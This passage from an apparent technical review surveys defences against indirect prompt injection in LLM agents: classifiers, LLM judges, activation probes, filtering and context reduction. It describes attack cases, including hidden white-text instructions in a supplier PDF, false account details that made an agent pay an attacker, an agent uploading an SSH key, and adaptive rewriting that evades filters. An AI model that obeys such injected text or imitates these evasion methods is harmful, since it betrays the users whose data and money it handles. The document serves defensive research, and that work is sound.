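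Detection rankings did not carry over reliably from one test set to another, but false positive rates were consistent across the two agent benchmarks. A company can measure false positives on its own documents without any attack examples. Liu's detection figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work in real use, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test and tested only fixed attacks.

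Even a good classifier can miss an attack that sounds harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested one such instruction inside an ordinary document. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 scored it 0.005 and the smaller version 0.003, because the score depends mostly on how harmful the instruction sounds. A request to email a price list sounds like normal office work, but in the purchasing assistant's case it would be theft.

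### A second language model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the user's request together with the incoming text and decides whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. It can therefore recognise that a supplier's offer should not contain a request for rival quotes.

Liu tested two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters as judges. While flagging 1% of harmless texts, they caught 57.4% and 55.3% of the injections in AgentDojo, and 54.3% and 78.3% in τ-bench. Horizon-Labs did better on both benchmarks with a much smaller model. What the judge is asked matters a great deal. Liu asked about unwanted actions, and one judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA injections that altered the answer to the user's own question.

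*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four wordings of an LLM judge's prompt. With one wording, the judge caught 11% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless texts, while with another it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. A single accuracy figure for an LLM judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

Judges are also slow, taking about one second per item according to Kale and Vishwanath (2026) in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Red Hat points out that a smaller, faster judge may fail to decode a disguised instruction that the main model can decode and follow, while an equally capable judge makes every request slower and more expensive. The judge is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. Many systems use a judge only on text that a cheaper filter has already flagged.

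### Probes on internal activations

While a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states, and a probe classifies these instead of the words. In its simplest form, a probe computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model, the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Kale and Vishwanath take *h* at the last token before the agent replies, when it has read the latest tool result but has not yet acted on it.

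The model computes *h* anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. It requires access to the model's internals, which the company running a closed model has but its customers do not. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results across many of its products. A probe can be useful even when an attack on the model succeeds. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes how a model may represent a risk internally and still make an unsafe tool call.

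In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the best usable judge caught 46.0%. Zhu and colleagues also report high accuracy for a probe that reads activations before the agent commits to an action.

But a probe can score well without recognising injections. Researchers have usually trained and tested probes on attacked conversations, comparing the moment after an injection arrives with other moments in the same conversations. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used no data from the model, only seven numbers describing the length of the text and the position in the conversation. It ranked a random attacked moment above a random harmless one between 91% and 98% of the time. The usual probes did so 97% to 100% of the time, so much of their performance could have come from length and position too.

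Kale and Vishwanath then tested the usual probes on the same moments with the injection removed. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases across six open models. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices laid out like an injection. Adding both kinds of harmless example to the probes' training data cut the false alarm rates to 17% and 11%, respectively.

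With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results, the retrained probe also caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 79%. In applications missing from its training data, it caught 82%, barely more than the usual probe's 80%. The test did not include attacks adapted to the probe.

Reducing false alarms saves time when each one triggers a slower check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, if 1% of tool results carried an attack, the usual probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 of every million results to a second check, while the retrained probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that would take 88 hours with the usual probe and 21 with the retrained one.

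### Over-defence

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it contains words that often appear in attacks. A supplier who writes "please disregard our previous quotation" is correcting a price, but a filter that has learned to associate "disregard" and "previous" with attacks may block the letter.

Researchers often measure the problem with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain such trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a safety classifier, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other classifiers flagged none, so over-defence is avoidable. But *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that NotInject may understate the problem because its creators built the prompts around trigger words. It adds harmless security-related prompts from public sources and finds over-defence there too.

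*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) provides more direct evidence that individual words cause these refusals. Adding one trigger word to harmless text raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while comparable words had no such effect. Trigger words affected both filters and models trained to resist injection. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) gives the example of a model trained with StruQ that refused software documentation because the text explained how to "ignore" differences in spacing.

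Better training examples reduce false alarms. When Kale and Vishwanath added their harmless look-alikes to the training data of a simple classifier based on word frequencies, the share of new look-alikes it flagged fell from 81% to 4%. Automatically removing links, tables and other markup can also help. In Liu's tests, this cut the share of software project pages that PIGuard wrongly flagged from 24.6% to 5.6%. If the filter reads a cleaned version, the model should receive that version too. Otherwise, an attacker could hide an injection in the markup that the filter never checked.

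### Dropping a document or cutting out a passage

If the filter drops the whole PDF, the white paragraph cannot affect the assistant, but the buyer gets no comparison. Anyone who can add a sentence to a document can then stop the assistant from reading it. He et al. found that an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its tasks under one attack.

Cutting only the suspect passages out of a document often removes something the task needs. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) split every tool result into sentences and removed those a classifier flagged. With PIGuard as the classifier, the success rate of a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini fell from 58.6% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present also fell, from 66.7% to 43.9%. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a more capable agent, that share fell from 89.5% to 45.6%.

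DataFilter, a language model trained to remove only the injection from a text, reduced task performance much less. With this filter, GPT-4o-mini still completed 64.9% of its tasks, although 12.6% of the fixed attacks worked.

Splitting text into short pieces can also make injections harder to detect. When Ma and colleagues applied Prompt Guard sentence by sentence, the fixed attack's success rate fell only from 58.6% to 54.2%. Liu ran the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on segments of up to 512 tokens, and it caught 69.4% of AgentDojo injections. The two tests also differed in their attacks and thresholds, so segment length may explain only part of the gap.

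How to handle a flagged document depends on how much the user needs it. An assistant researching suppliers on the web can drop one suspicious page out of twenty and lose little information. If the flagged document is the renewal offer itself, holding it back and showing the buyer the suspicious passage makes more sense.

### AutoDojo and the limits of detection

PIGuard's 0% comes from a static test. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test what happens when the attacker adapts. It has a language model rewrite existing injections over six rounds. The model is given only the success rate of each earlier version. It has no access to the agent's internals and is not told which defence is in place, so the test represents an attacker with fairly modest resources.

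AutoDojo raised the success rate against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. The filter still provided some protection, since AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time without it. With PIGuard in place, the success rate was much lower on the other four main models, ranging from 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks even without a filter, so its low rate is little evidence of how well PIGuard works.

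The result also depended on how much the user left to the document. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups and reported these success rates for AutoDojo on GPT-4o-mini:

| What the user specifies | Example | No filter | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | Change my address to the one I give here | 32.3% | 17.3% |
| The action, but not all its details | Pay the bill in this file | 60.5% | 31.1% |
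| Neither | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 79.2% | 54.2% |

The figure for tasks where the user specifies neither is 64% in the abstract but 54.2% in the detailed results. That group has only 24 attack cases, so the exact figure matters less than the pattern. These tasks were already the most vulnerable without a filter, and PIGuard reduced the attack success rate by only about a third on them, compared with nearly half on the others.

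Ma and colleagues explain that injected instructions are hard to filter out when a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list, because every item on the list is supposed to cause an action. An attacker can add an item in the same style as the rest, without addressing the AI or telling it to disregard anything. A filter that looks for instruction-like text would find nothing unusual about that item. If the filter removed every item that called for an action, it would also delete the user's own tasks.

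Details supplied by a document create a similar problem. In one of Ma and colleagues' banking runs, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the injected text was ordinary billing information that listed the attacker's account as the destination. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. Nothing in the wording distinguished the false account number from a real one. To catch it, the agent would have needed to know which account the supplier uses.

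Ma and colleagues think that retraining the filter on AutoDojo's attacks would help against a wider range of wording. An attacker could then run the same search against the retrained filter. Filtering still makes attacks harder, because an injection mild enough to pass may be too weak to redirect the agent. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model had revised its text mainly to get past the filter, which made the agent more likely to ignore it.

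## Why a smaller context lowers exposure

Text that never enters the context cannot influence the model, however carefully an attacker has worded it. A filter, by contrast, has to recognise an injection to stop it, and Ma and colleagues' false billing details looked exactly like real ones.

A smaller context has three separate benefits that people often confuse: fewer places for an injection to enter, less private data to leak, and less text competing with the developer's instructions. A change that brings one of these benefits may not bring the others. For example, removing the purchasing assistant's access to rival quotes protects the quotes, but the paragraph of white text in the supplier's PDF is just as likely to enter the context.

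### Fewer places for an injection to enter

Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing assistant what steel brackets should cost, and a search tool returns *n* items, such as emails, contracts and web pages. Call an item poisoned if it contains an injection, and let *p* be the chance of that. The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts at an attack. If the items are independent, all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is poisoned is

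1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, five items give a chance of 0.5% and 200 items give 18.1%.

A poisoned item does harm only if the model obeys it. If the model does so with probability *s*, each item hijacks the assistant with probability *ps*, and the chance of at least one hijacking is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for *p* = 0.1% and two values of *s*. The higher value is close to the average that Nguyen and colleagues measured for undefended agents in INFUSE. The lower value is the rate at which closed commercial models obeyed the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web.

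| Items read | At least one is poisoned | Model obeys at least one (*s* = 20%) | Model obeys at least one (*s* = 0.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.40% | 0.012% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 3.9% | 0.12% |

As long as these chances are small, they grow almost in proportion to *n*, so reading five items instead of 200 cuts the risk of a hijacking about fortyfold for either value of *s*, provided that *s* does not change with context length. The risk still adds up over many tasks. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would take in about 200 poisoned items if each task reads 200 items, and about five if each reads five.

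The value of *p* varies widely. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight in every million web addresses they searched, which would put the chance of a poisoned page among 200 random ones at 0.16%. Their count is a lower bound, and a supplier's inbox is not a random sample of the web. They also found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million.

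Because items differ in this way, most of the reduction in exposure comes from removing text that outsiders can write. If only trusted employees can edit the company's price lists, *p* is close to zero for each list. Removing 195 price lists would make the context much shorter but leave the exposure almost unchanged.

### When the items are not independent

The 9,676 poisoned pages in that web search came from only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, so pages from the same site are likely to be poisoned or clean together. In the extreme case, where the *n* items are either all poisoned or all clean, the chance of meeting an injection is *p* whether the assistant reads five items or 200. For a given *p*, clustering therefore makes the formula overstate both the risk and the benefit of reading fewer items.

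Injections also often stay on a page for a long time. Of the poisoned pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in the saved copy. If an assistant returns to the same page every week, its chances of encountering an injection are therefore not independent from one visit to the next.

An attacker who writes a document for a particular question poses a more serious problem. Search tools rank items by how well they match the question, so a page written to answer what steel brackets cost may rank first. Cutting the context from 200 items to the top five would then not remove it.

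Suppose that such a document exists for 1% of questions and always reaches the top five, while the other items carry the same risk as before. The chance of reading an injection is then 19.0% with 200 items and 1.5% with five. Cutting to five items still removes most of the risk, but no further cut can bring it below 1% while the assistant reads the top result. The renewal offer is a harder case because the buyer has asked about that document, so it has to be in the context, however small.

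*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested how well selecting passages by relevance withstands such an attacker. The researchers planted injections in the source texts for 694 questions, then gave the model only the passages most relevant to each question. Across five kinds of fixed attack, keeping the five passages closest in meaning to the question cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 70.5% to 7.6%. Their own method, which also favours passages that fit well with one another, cut it to 0.6%. The filter did not need to recognise attacks, because the injected requests were unrelated to the question.

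The team then gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and planted injections that matched the topic. These succeeded 4.8% of the time when the method kept five passages from a short text, and 23.2% of the time when it kept 40 passages from a text of about 4,000 words. With no defence, the same injections succeeded 90.2% and 98.9% of the time. Selection still stopped most of the targeted injections, though it had stopped far more of the fixed ones. The higher success rate with 40 passages may be partly because the attacker has more places to fill, but the texts also differed in length.

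### Less private data to leak

An injection can make an assistant leak only what is already in its context or what its tools can fetch. For the renewal offer, the context contains the system prompt, the buyer's request, the offer and the current contract. If the assistant has no access to anything else, the white paragraph can expose the contract terms but not the rival quotes.

An assistant that can search for the quotes can expose them even if they are left out of its initial context. A developer therefore has to include everything the assistant's tools can open when assessing exposure, even files it has not yet read.

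The agents in INFUSE could access a great deal because they could run any command. In eleven of the attack scenarios, the attacker tried to steal data such as passwords or SSH keys, the files that let a user log in to a server. Nguyen and colleagues describe an example in which a comment in a program for training a model contained an instruction to upload a private SSH key. The agent uploaded the key, which was possible because it had access to it.

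This limit also holds against adaptive attackers. A better-worded injection may succeed more often, but it cannot retrieve a file that is not in the context and that no tool can reach. The benefit also multiplies with that of having fewer entry points. If a developer halves both the chance of a successful attack and the number of records within reach, the expected number of leaked records falls to as little as a quarter.

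Limiting the data an assistant can access does not prevent harms that involve no secrets. An injection can still falsify a price comparison or send a payment to the wrong account. A developer also cannot remove data that the task needs, such as the contract an assistant is negotiating.

Privacy law has a similar principle called data minimisation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Context reduction applies the same test to a single task. If the task is to compare one offer with one contract, a file belongs in the context only if the comparison requires it.

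The regulation and limits on context differ in scope. The regulation protects personal data, while a supplier's price may be a trade secret that identifies nobody. A company may also lawfully hold records that the assistant does not need for its current task. Still, a company that has sorted its data by purpose to comply with the law has already partly decided what each task may access.

### Less text competing with the instructions

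A model uses a mechanism called attention to weight earlier tokens when it computes the next token. The weights add up to 1, so each token added to the context can take some weight away from the developer's instructions. Training can offset this by teaching the model to keep giving those instructions a large share, which is why the effect has to be measured.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes earlier research in which models followed their system prompt less closely after a few rounds of dialogue, which the researchers attributed to fading attention. In the paper's own experiments, models followed an instruction more closely when their attention to it was increased, but they also predicted text slightly less well and tended to repeat the instruction in their answers.

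#### Longer texts and injected instructions

The most direct evidence on injections comes from Phan and colleagues, who expanded the 694 short texts to an average of 4,032 words while keeping the questions and answers the same. Without a defence, the extra length made little difference to the five fixed attacks. Their average success rate rose from 87.2% to 87.4% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 70.5% to 75.5% on Llama-3.1-70B, and fell from 76.5% to 73.5% on Qwen3-30B.

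Longer texts weakened the developer's warnings much more. With one warning in the prompt, the attack success rate rose from 43.1% in short texts to 81.4% in long ones, and with another it rose from 51.1% to 80.4%. Length mattered less when the prompt repeated the user's task after the text. With this defense, fixed attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 29.4% of the time in short texts and 25.5% in long ones, but the success rate of injections that matched the topic rose from 16.3% to 39.8%.

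These results suggest that added text can make a warning less effective without making the injection any stronger. The results come from older open models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

Two tests that include newer models found no simple link between length and hijacking. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared 15 files from coding projects and found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded slightly less often in longer files, but the association was weak and, with so few files, could easily be chance. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that the position of an injection in a long document changes how often it succeeds, so documents of equal length may carry different risks.

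Nguyen and colleagues found that models with longer average runs were hijacked more often, with a correlation of about 0.50 across models. Within each model, though, longer runs were not associated with more hijackings, and one would expect some association if length itself caused the failures. Models that take more steps may differ in other ways, such as how readily they carry out instructions they find during a run. The team does not claim that longer runs cause attacks to succeed.

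#### Rules that fade during a session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well 12 models followed eight formatting rules during a simulated debugging session. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of sessions at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

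Gamage's conclusion that models gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements is broader than the detailed results support. Most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points and, for Mistral, also from a ban on code blocks. Mistral's compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher, while Qwen 3.5 often left out a closing phrase that the rules required. The test also included no security rules, so it cannot show how quickly models would stop following a ban on sending passwords.

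The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing cloud-computing tools, which usually led to more violations. Gamage also tested two models with neutral descriptions of similar length. The content of the original descriptions accounted for 62% of the added violations in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of them in Llama 3.3 70B. Removing tools that the task does not need may therefore help more than removing the same amount of neutral text.

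A model may break a rule that it can still repeat. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes models that correctly state a constraint but fail to apply it in their answers. A developer who asks the assistant late in a session whether it remembers its instructions therefore learns little about whether it will follow them.

The developer's own instructions can also compete with one another. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, which has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models also wrote almost no essays that followed all 80 rules.

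Some decline is inevitable, because more rules give a model more chances to break one. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each of 80 rules as reliably as it followed each of 10, and breaking one rule had not affected its chance of breaking another, about 60% of its essays would still have followed all 80. It is therefore worth cutting unnecessary rules from a system prompt, even though no outsider wrote them.

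#### Refusals and newer models

Long contexts can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request from its own user. This is a jailbreak problem rather than prompt injection, but it shows how well a model's trained behaviour holds up. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to simulated tasks for four models. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5's stayed high.

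A higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean a model is safer. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%, so it may have refused some requests because it could no longer do the work. In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding after the task did more damage than padding before it. This fits the finding that repeating the task after a long text works better than putting a warning in the prompt.

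A longer context also has room for more examples. Models imitate patterns in their context, and research on prompts with very many examples suggests that these patterns can gradually outweigh what the model learned in training. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) cites earlier work that found even trained safety behaviour weakens in sufficiently long contexts. It adds that a more capable model does not remove the problem, so its system checks a robot's movements with tools that keep the safety limits outside the context.

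The effect is smaller in some newer models. In Eliav's test, all five models recalled facts almost perfectly from texts of up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash still answered between 93% and 100% of questions correctly, depending on how Eliav formatted the text, while Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% correctly. Near that length, Sonnet 5 also gave no usable answer to 78.8% of questions containing a false claim, compared with 15.4% in the shortest text.

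Instruction-following has improved unevenly too. Gemma 4 31B broke Gamage's rules in only two of 363 sessions, although Gamage could not establish why. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had refused a harmful request later carried it out under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in at most 10% of cases, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The much older Llama-3.3-70B also stayed within 10%, so newer models are not always more resistant. The test measured persistence under pressure, which depends only partly on context length.

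Shortening a text can even make an injection more effective if it removes useful information. This may be why the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected worked more often on plain text than on the much longer HTML code, which contained signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. But part of the difference came from the 20.3% of HTML trials that ended in errors, mostly because the pages were too long for the model.

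A developer can therefore rely on the three benefits to different degrees. The developer can estimate the reduction in entry points from the number of items and how likely each is to be poisoned, with an allowance for targeted documents. The limit on leaks depends on which files the developer puts in the context or lets the tools reach. Any improvement in how well the assistant follows its instructions depends on the model, so the developer has to measure it again whenever the model changes.

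## Ways to reduce the context, and what each one loses

A developer can cut text from the purchasing assistant's context at every stage, from the tool descriptions at the start to the long history at the end, but must choose what to cut before knowing exactly what the assistant will need.

### Tools and secrets

An assistant needs only two tools to compare an offer with a contract, one to open files and one to save a draft, but it may have dozens more. With a tool filter, a language model reads the buyer's request before any untrusted text arrives and picks the tools for the task, and software withholds the rest. Without a tool for sending email, the assistant cannot send one, even if the white paragraph contains an instruction to do so. The filter also shortens the context, because the context includes a description of each available tool.

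*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested a tool filter on AgentDojo with three open models. The filter cut the success rate of the strongest fixed attack it tested from 26% to 6% on gpt-oss-120b, from 22% to 6% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 30% to 8% on Qwen3-32B. With no attack present, gpt-oss-120b completed slightly more tasks with the filter than without it, while Qwen3-32B's completion rate fell from 83.5% to 72.2%.

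The loss can be far greater. When *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool filter on Qwen3-Max as a comparison for its own defence, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.2% of its ordinary tasks, down from 85.6%. AgentDojo may also understate the loss in real work. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, and an agent that changes its plan may need a tool that the filter has withheld.

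A tool filter doesn't prevent misuse of the tools that remain. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can only find and move files. An injection could still make it look for sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

Secrets in the system prompt are easier to remove. The software that carries out tool calls can hold the password for the company's file store. The model requests a contract by number and the software adds the password, so the task loses nothing. The highest price the company will pay is harder to remove because the assistant needs it to judge an offer. Software could keep the limit and answer only whether a price is acceptable, but then the assistant could not tell the buyer how far apart the two sides are. A hijacked assistant might still work out the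 limit by trying one price after another.

### Fewer passages from fewer files

When the assistant searches the internal files, the search software can leave out files the buyer has no right to open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for a booking assistant, which should have the same access to calendars as its user. The user loses nothing, and cannot use the assistant to read a colleague's appointments. But an injection in a file the buyer may open still reaches the assistant. If the buyer is entitled to see rival quotes, the developer also has to restrict the search to the supplier the buyer is asking about.

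The software can then return only the few passages closest to the question. In Phan and colleagues' tests, this worked well against unrelated injections but less well against those written to match the topic. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same weakness in résumé screening, where a candidate can reach the top results by writing a résumé to fit the public job advertisement.

Short extracts can also omit a condition that changes the answer. Suppose page two of the contract gives a price of €4 per bracket, and page eight limits that price to orders above 10,000. A search for the bracket price may return only page two, and the assistant would then quote the contract accurately but give the buyer bad advice. An attacker can cause such an omission deliberately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by showing passages from its leaflet.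 Every passage is genuine, but a user could persuade the model to leave out the contraindications (reasons not to take the medicine). Returning whole sections with their conditions reduces this risk but adds more text to the context.

### Fields in place of documents

A price comparison may need only a price, a date, a minimum order and a supplier number. A separate model with no tools can read the PDF and fill in these fields. Ordinary software then checks that the price is a number, the date is valid and the supplier number is on the company's list. It passes only the four values to the main assistant, which therefore never receives the white paragraph in the PDF.

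*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses data types to limit what can pass from the model that reads untrusted text to the model that chooses actions. A whole number or a yes-or-no value can pass because it has no room for an injected command, but free text cannot. *AgentSys* (2026) applies a similar rule to every tool result. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw result and returns a small set of named values, and fixed rules reject anything that does not match the agreed form.

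The assistant loses any information that has no field, such as an offer of free delivery for signing by Friday. A field for remarks could hold that offer, but it could also hold the white paragraph, so injected text could get through again. A fixed list of options is safer, with "other" to signal that the buyer should read the original. Some free text is hard to avoid, such as function names in a software manual. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting such names to 30 characters, which makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that an injection survives.

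Checking a value's type doesn't show that the value is true, so a false account number passes if it has the right number of digits. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) bases a defence on the observation that tools usually return senders and account numbers in typed fields, while injections arrive as free text. But an attacker who sends an email also controls the address in its sender field, and the team had to test that case separately.

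#### Parsing tool results with a model

A developer can define the fields in advance for a price comparison, but not for every task a general assistant might receive. Yu and colleagues have the model define the fields as it works.

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the model states what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. An age, for example, should be between 0 and 120.
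2. After the tool returns its result, the model extracts only the data that fits this description. The agent never receives the rest.
3. Some tasks need a long text, such as an email to summarise. The method therefore shows the text to the model and watches whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the passages that caused the call.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo without the defence and with all three steps, using the strongest of the three attacks the team tried.

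| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 48.5% | 56.3% → 52.4% | 26.4% → 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% → 28.9% | 35.1% → 26.0% | 22.2% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% → 45.4% | 66.0% → 47.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

Few defences tested on AgentDojo bring attacks this close to zero, but the agents also completed between a fifth and almost half fewer ordinary tasks. Much of Qwen3-32B's loss came from the third step, in which the model often misclassified normal data as an attack and deleted it. With parsing alone, it completed 63.9% of its tasks, and 72.2% when the parser was also given the whole conversation. Llama-3.1-70B did worse with the conversation, falling from 38.1% to 25.8%, perhaps because the extra text confused it.

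The low attack success rates come from a static test. A language model, rather than ordinary software, decides whether a value fits the description, so a better-worded injection might mislead it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop an attacker who supplies a false value instead of an instruction, like the false billing details in Ma and colleagues' tests.

### Removing the user's prompt before a later step

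An injection can also arrive in the user's own message, because the user is malicious or has pasted text from a stranger's website. The context-minimization pattern, one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose, deals with this case. The agent first turns the request into a limited action, such as a database query. Software then removes the request from the context, and the model writes its answer from the result.

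In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to obtain a large discount. The chatbot converts the message into a search for current offers. The message is no longer in the context when the chatbot writes the quote, so it cannot influence the price. Similarly, a buyer might paste a supplier's email into the purchasing assistant and ask what the company now pays for the parts mentioned in the email. The assistant would extract the part numbers and look them up, and software would remove the email before the assistant replied.

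The pattern doesn't stop an injection in the material that the query returns, such as the white paragraph, which arrives in a document that the assistant has to read. The model also still reads the whole message when it writes the query, so an injection in the message could make it look up the wrong parts.

Anything the first step passes on can also carry the injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a doctor and rewords the doctor's diagnosis for the patient. Removing the patient's message before the rewording is not enough if the summary repeats the injection. The doctor might notice the injection, but not if it uses invisible characters. A stronger version of the pattern also removes the summary, so the model rewords the diagnosis without knowing what the patient said. The injection then cannot change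 the rewording, but it can still distort the summary the doctor relies on. Recording the symptoms in fixed fields, if they fit, would leave no room for an injection in the summary.

### AgentSentry: cleaning the context during a run

The methods so far remove text whether or not anyone has attacked the agent. AgentSentry (Zhang and colleagues, February 2026, since revised) instead tries to find the point where an injection diverted a run and removes only the text responsible. It works from outside the model, so developers can use it with closed commercial models.

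Suppose the purchasing assistant has just read the PDF and proposes to search for rival quotes. AgentSentry pauses before the search and takes these steps.

1. It replaces the buyer's request with a fixed test prompt that asks whether anything in the tool result tries to control the agent. The model quotes any such passages and states what action they would cause.
2. Software cuts the quoted passages out of a copy of the tool result and leaves the rest unchanged.
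3. The model chooses its next step again from the buyer's real request and the cleaned copy. Software records the proposal without carrying it out.
4. If the search no longer appears, the quoted passages were probably behind it. As confirmation, AgentSentry checks that the action from the test prompt also disappears when the model reads the cleaned copy.
5. The cleaned copy then replaces the original in the context, and the assistant continues with the comparison.

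The main score behind this decision is

*L* = *p*(*a* | request, original result) − *p*(*a* | request, cleaned result)

where *p* is the share of re-runs in which the model proposes the same action *a*. The team used one re-run of each kind, so *L* is 1 if the action disappears and 0 if it remains. AgentSentry also follows its scores over three successive tool results, to catch an injection that takes effect gradually. If the assistant would have searched for the quotes anyway, *L* is 0 and this comparison does not stop the search.

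Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo with three types of fixed attack, using 949 cases for each model. The table gives averages over the three types, without and then with the defence.

| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 50.4% → 74.1% | 78.4% → 76.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.9% → 0% | 40.2% → 71.7% | 72.2% → 75.3% |
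| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 57.7% → 82.5% | 85.6% → 80.4% |

AgentSentry therefore reduced ordinary task completion far less than parsing every result did, although the two tests used different models. Most of this advantage comes from letting the agent continue after cleaning the context. On office tasks with Qwen3-Max, stopping the run at each alarm also blocked every attack, but the agent finished only 55.4% of its tasks, compared with 92.3% when the context was cleaned and the run continued.

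The results were weaker outside AgentDojo's short tasks. The team built 96 longer attacks, in which the injection took effect after a delay, was stored in memory or was spread over as many as 24 items. Eleven of them succeeded. The team also wrote 36 attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own methods. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two still worked with AgentSentry in place. Both planted a false fact, such as a wrong recipient, which is the same gap that Yu and colleagues found in their parser. Because of the extra model calls, a task with no attack took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens.

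### Fresh contexts and stored memory

When the buyer moves on to another supplier, software can start a new context that contains only the system prompt and the new request. An injection in the previous supplier's PDF has no further effect, but the assistant also loses the buyer's instruction to give prices in euros. Within a single task, a developer can give each offer to its own sub-agent, like the workers in *AgentSys*, so that one supplier's text cannot affect how the assistant reads another's. But no sub-agent can detect a contradiction between two offers, and the main assistant can detect one only if it appears in the fields it receives.

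Many assistants make up for this forgetting with stored memory, which is notes saved in one session and loaded in another. If an injection gets into the notes, it is loaded with them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, also describes authority collapse. When software condenses its notes, it may keep a claim but drop the limits on how the agent may use it. For example, "The supplier's email gives a new bank account, not yet verified" could become "the supplier has a new bank account". Researchers found this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing each note with a label that records its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

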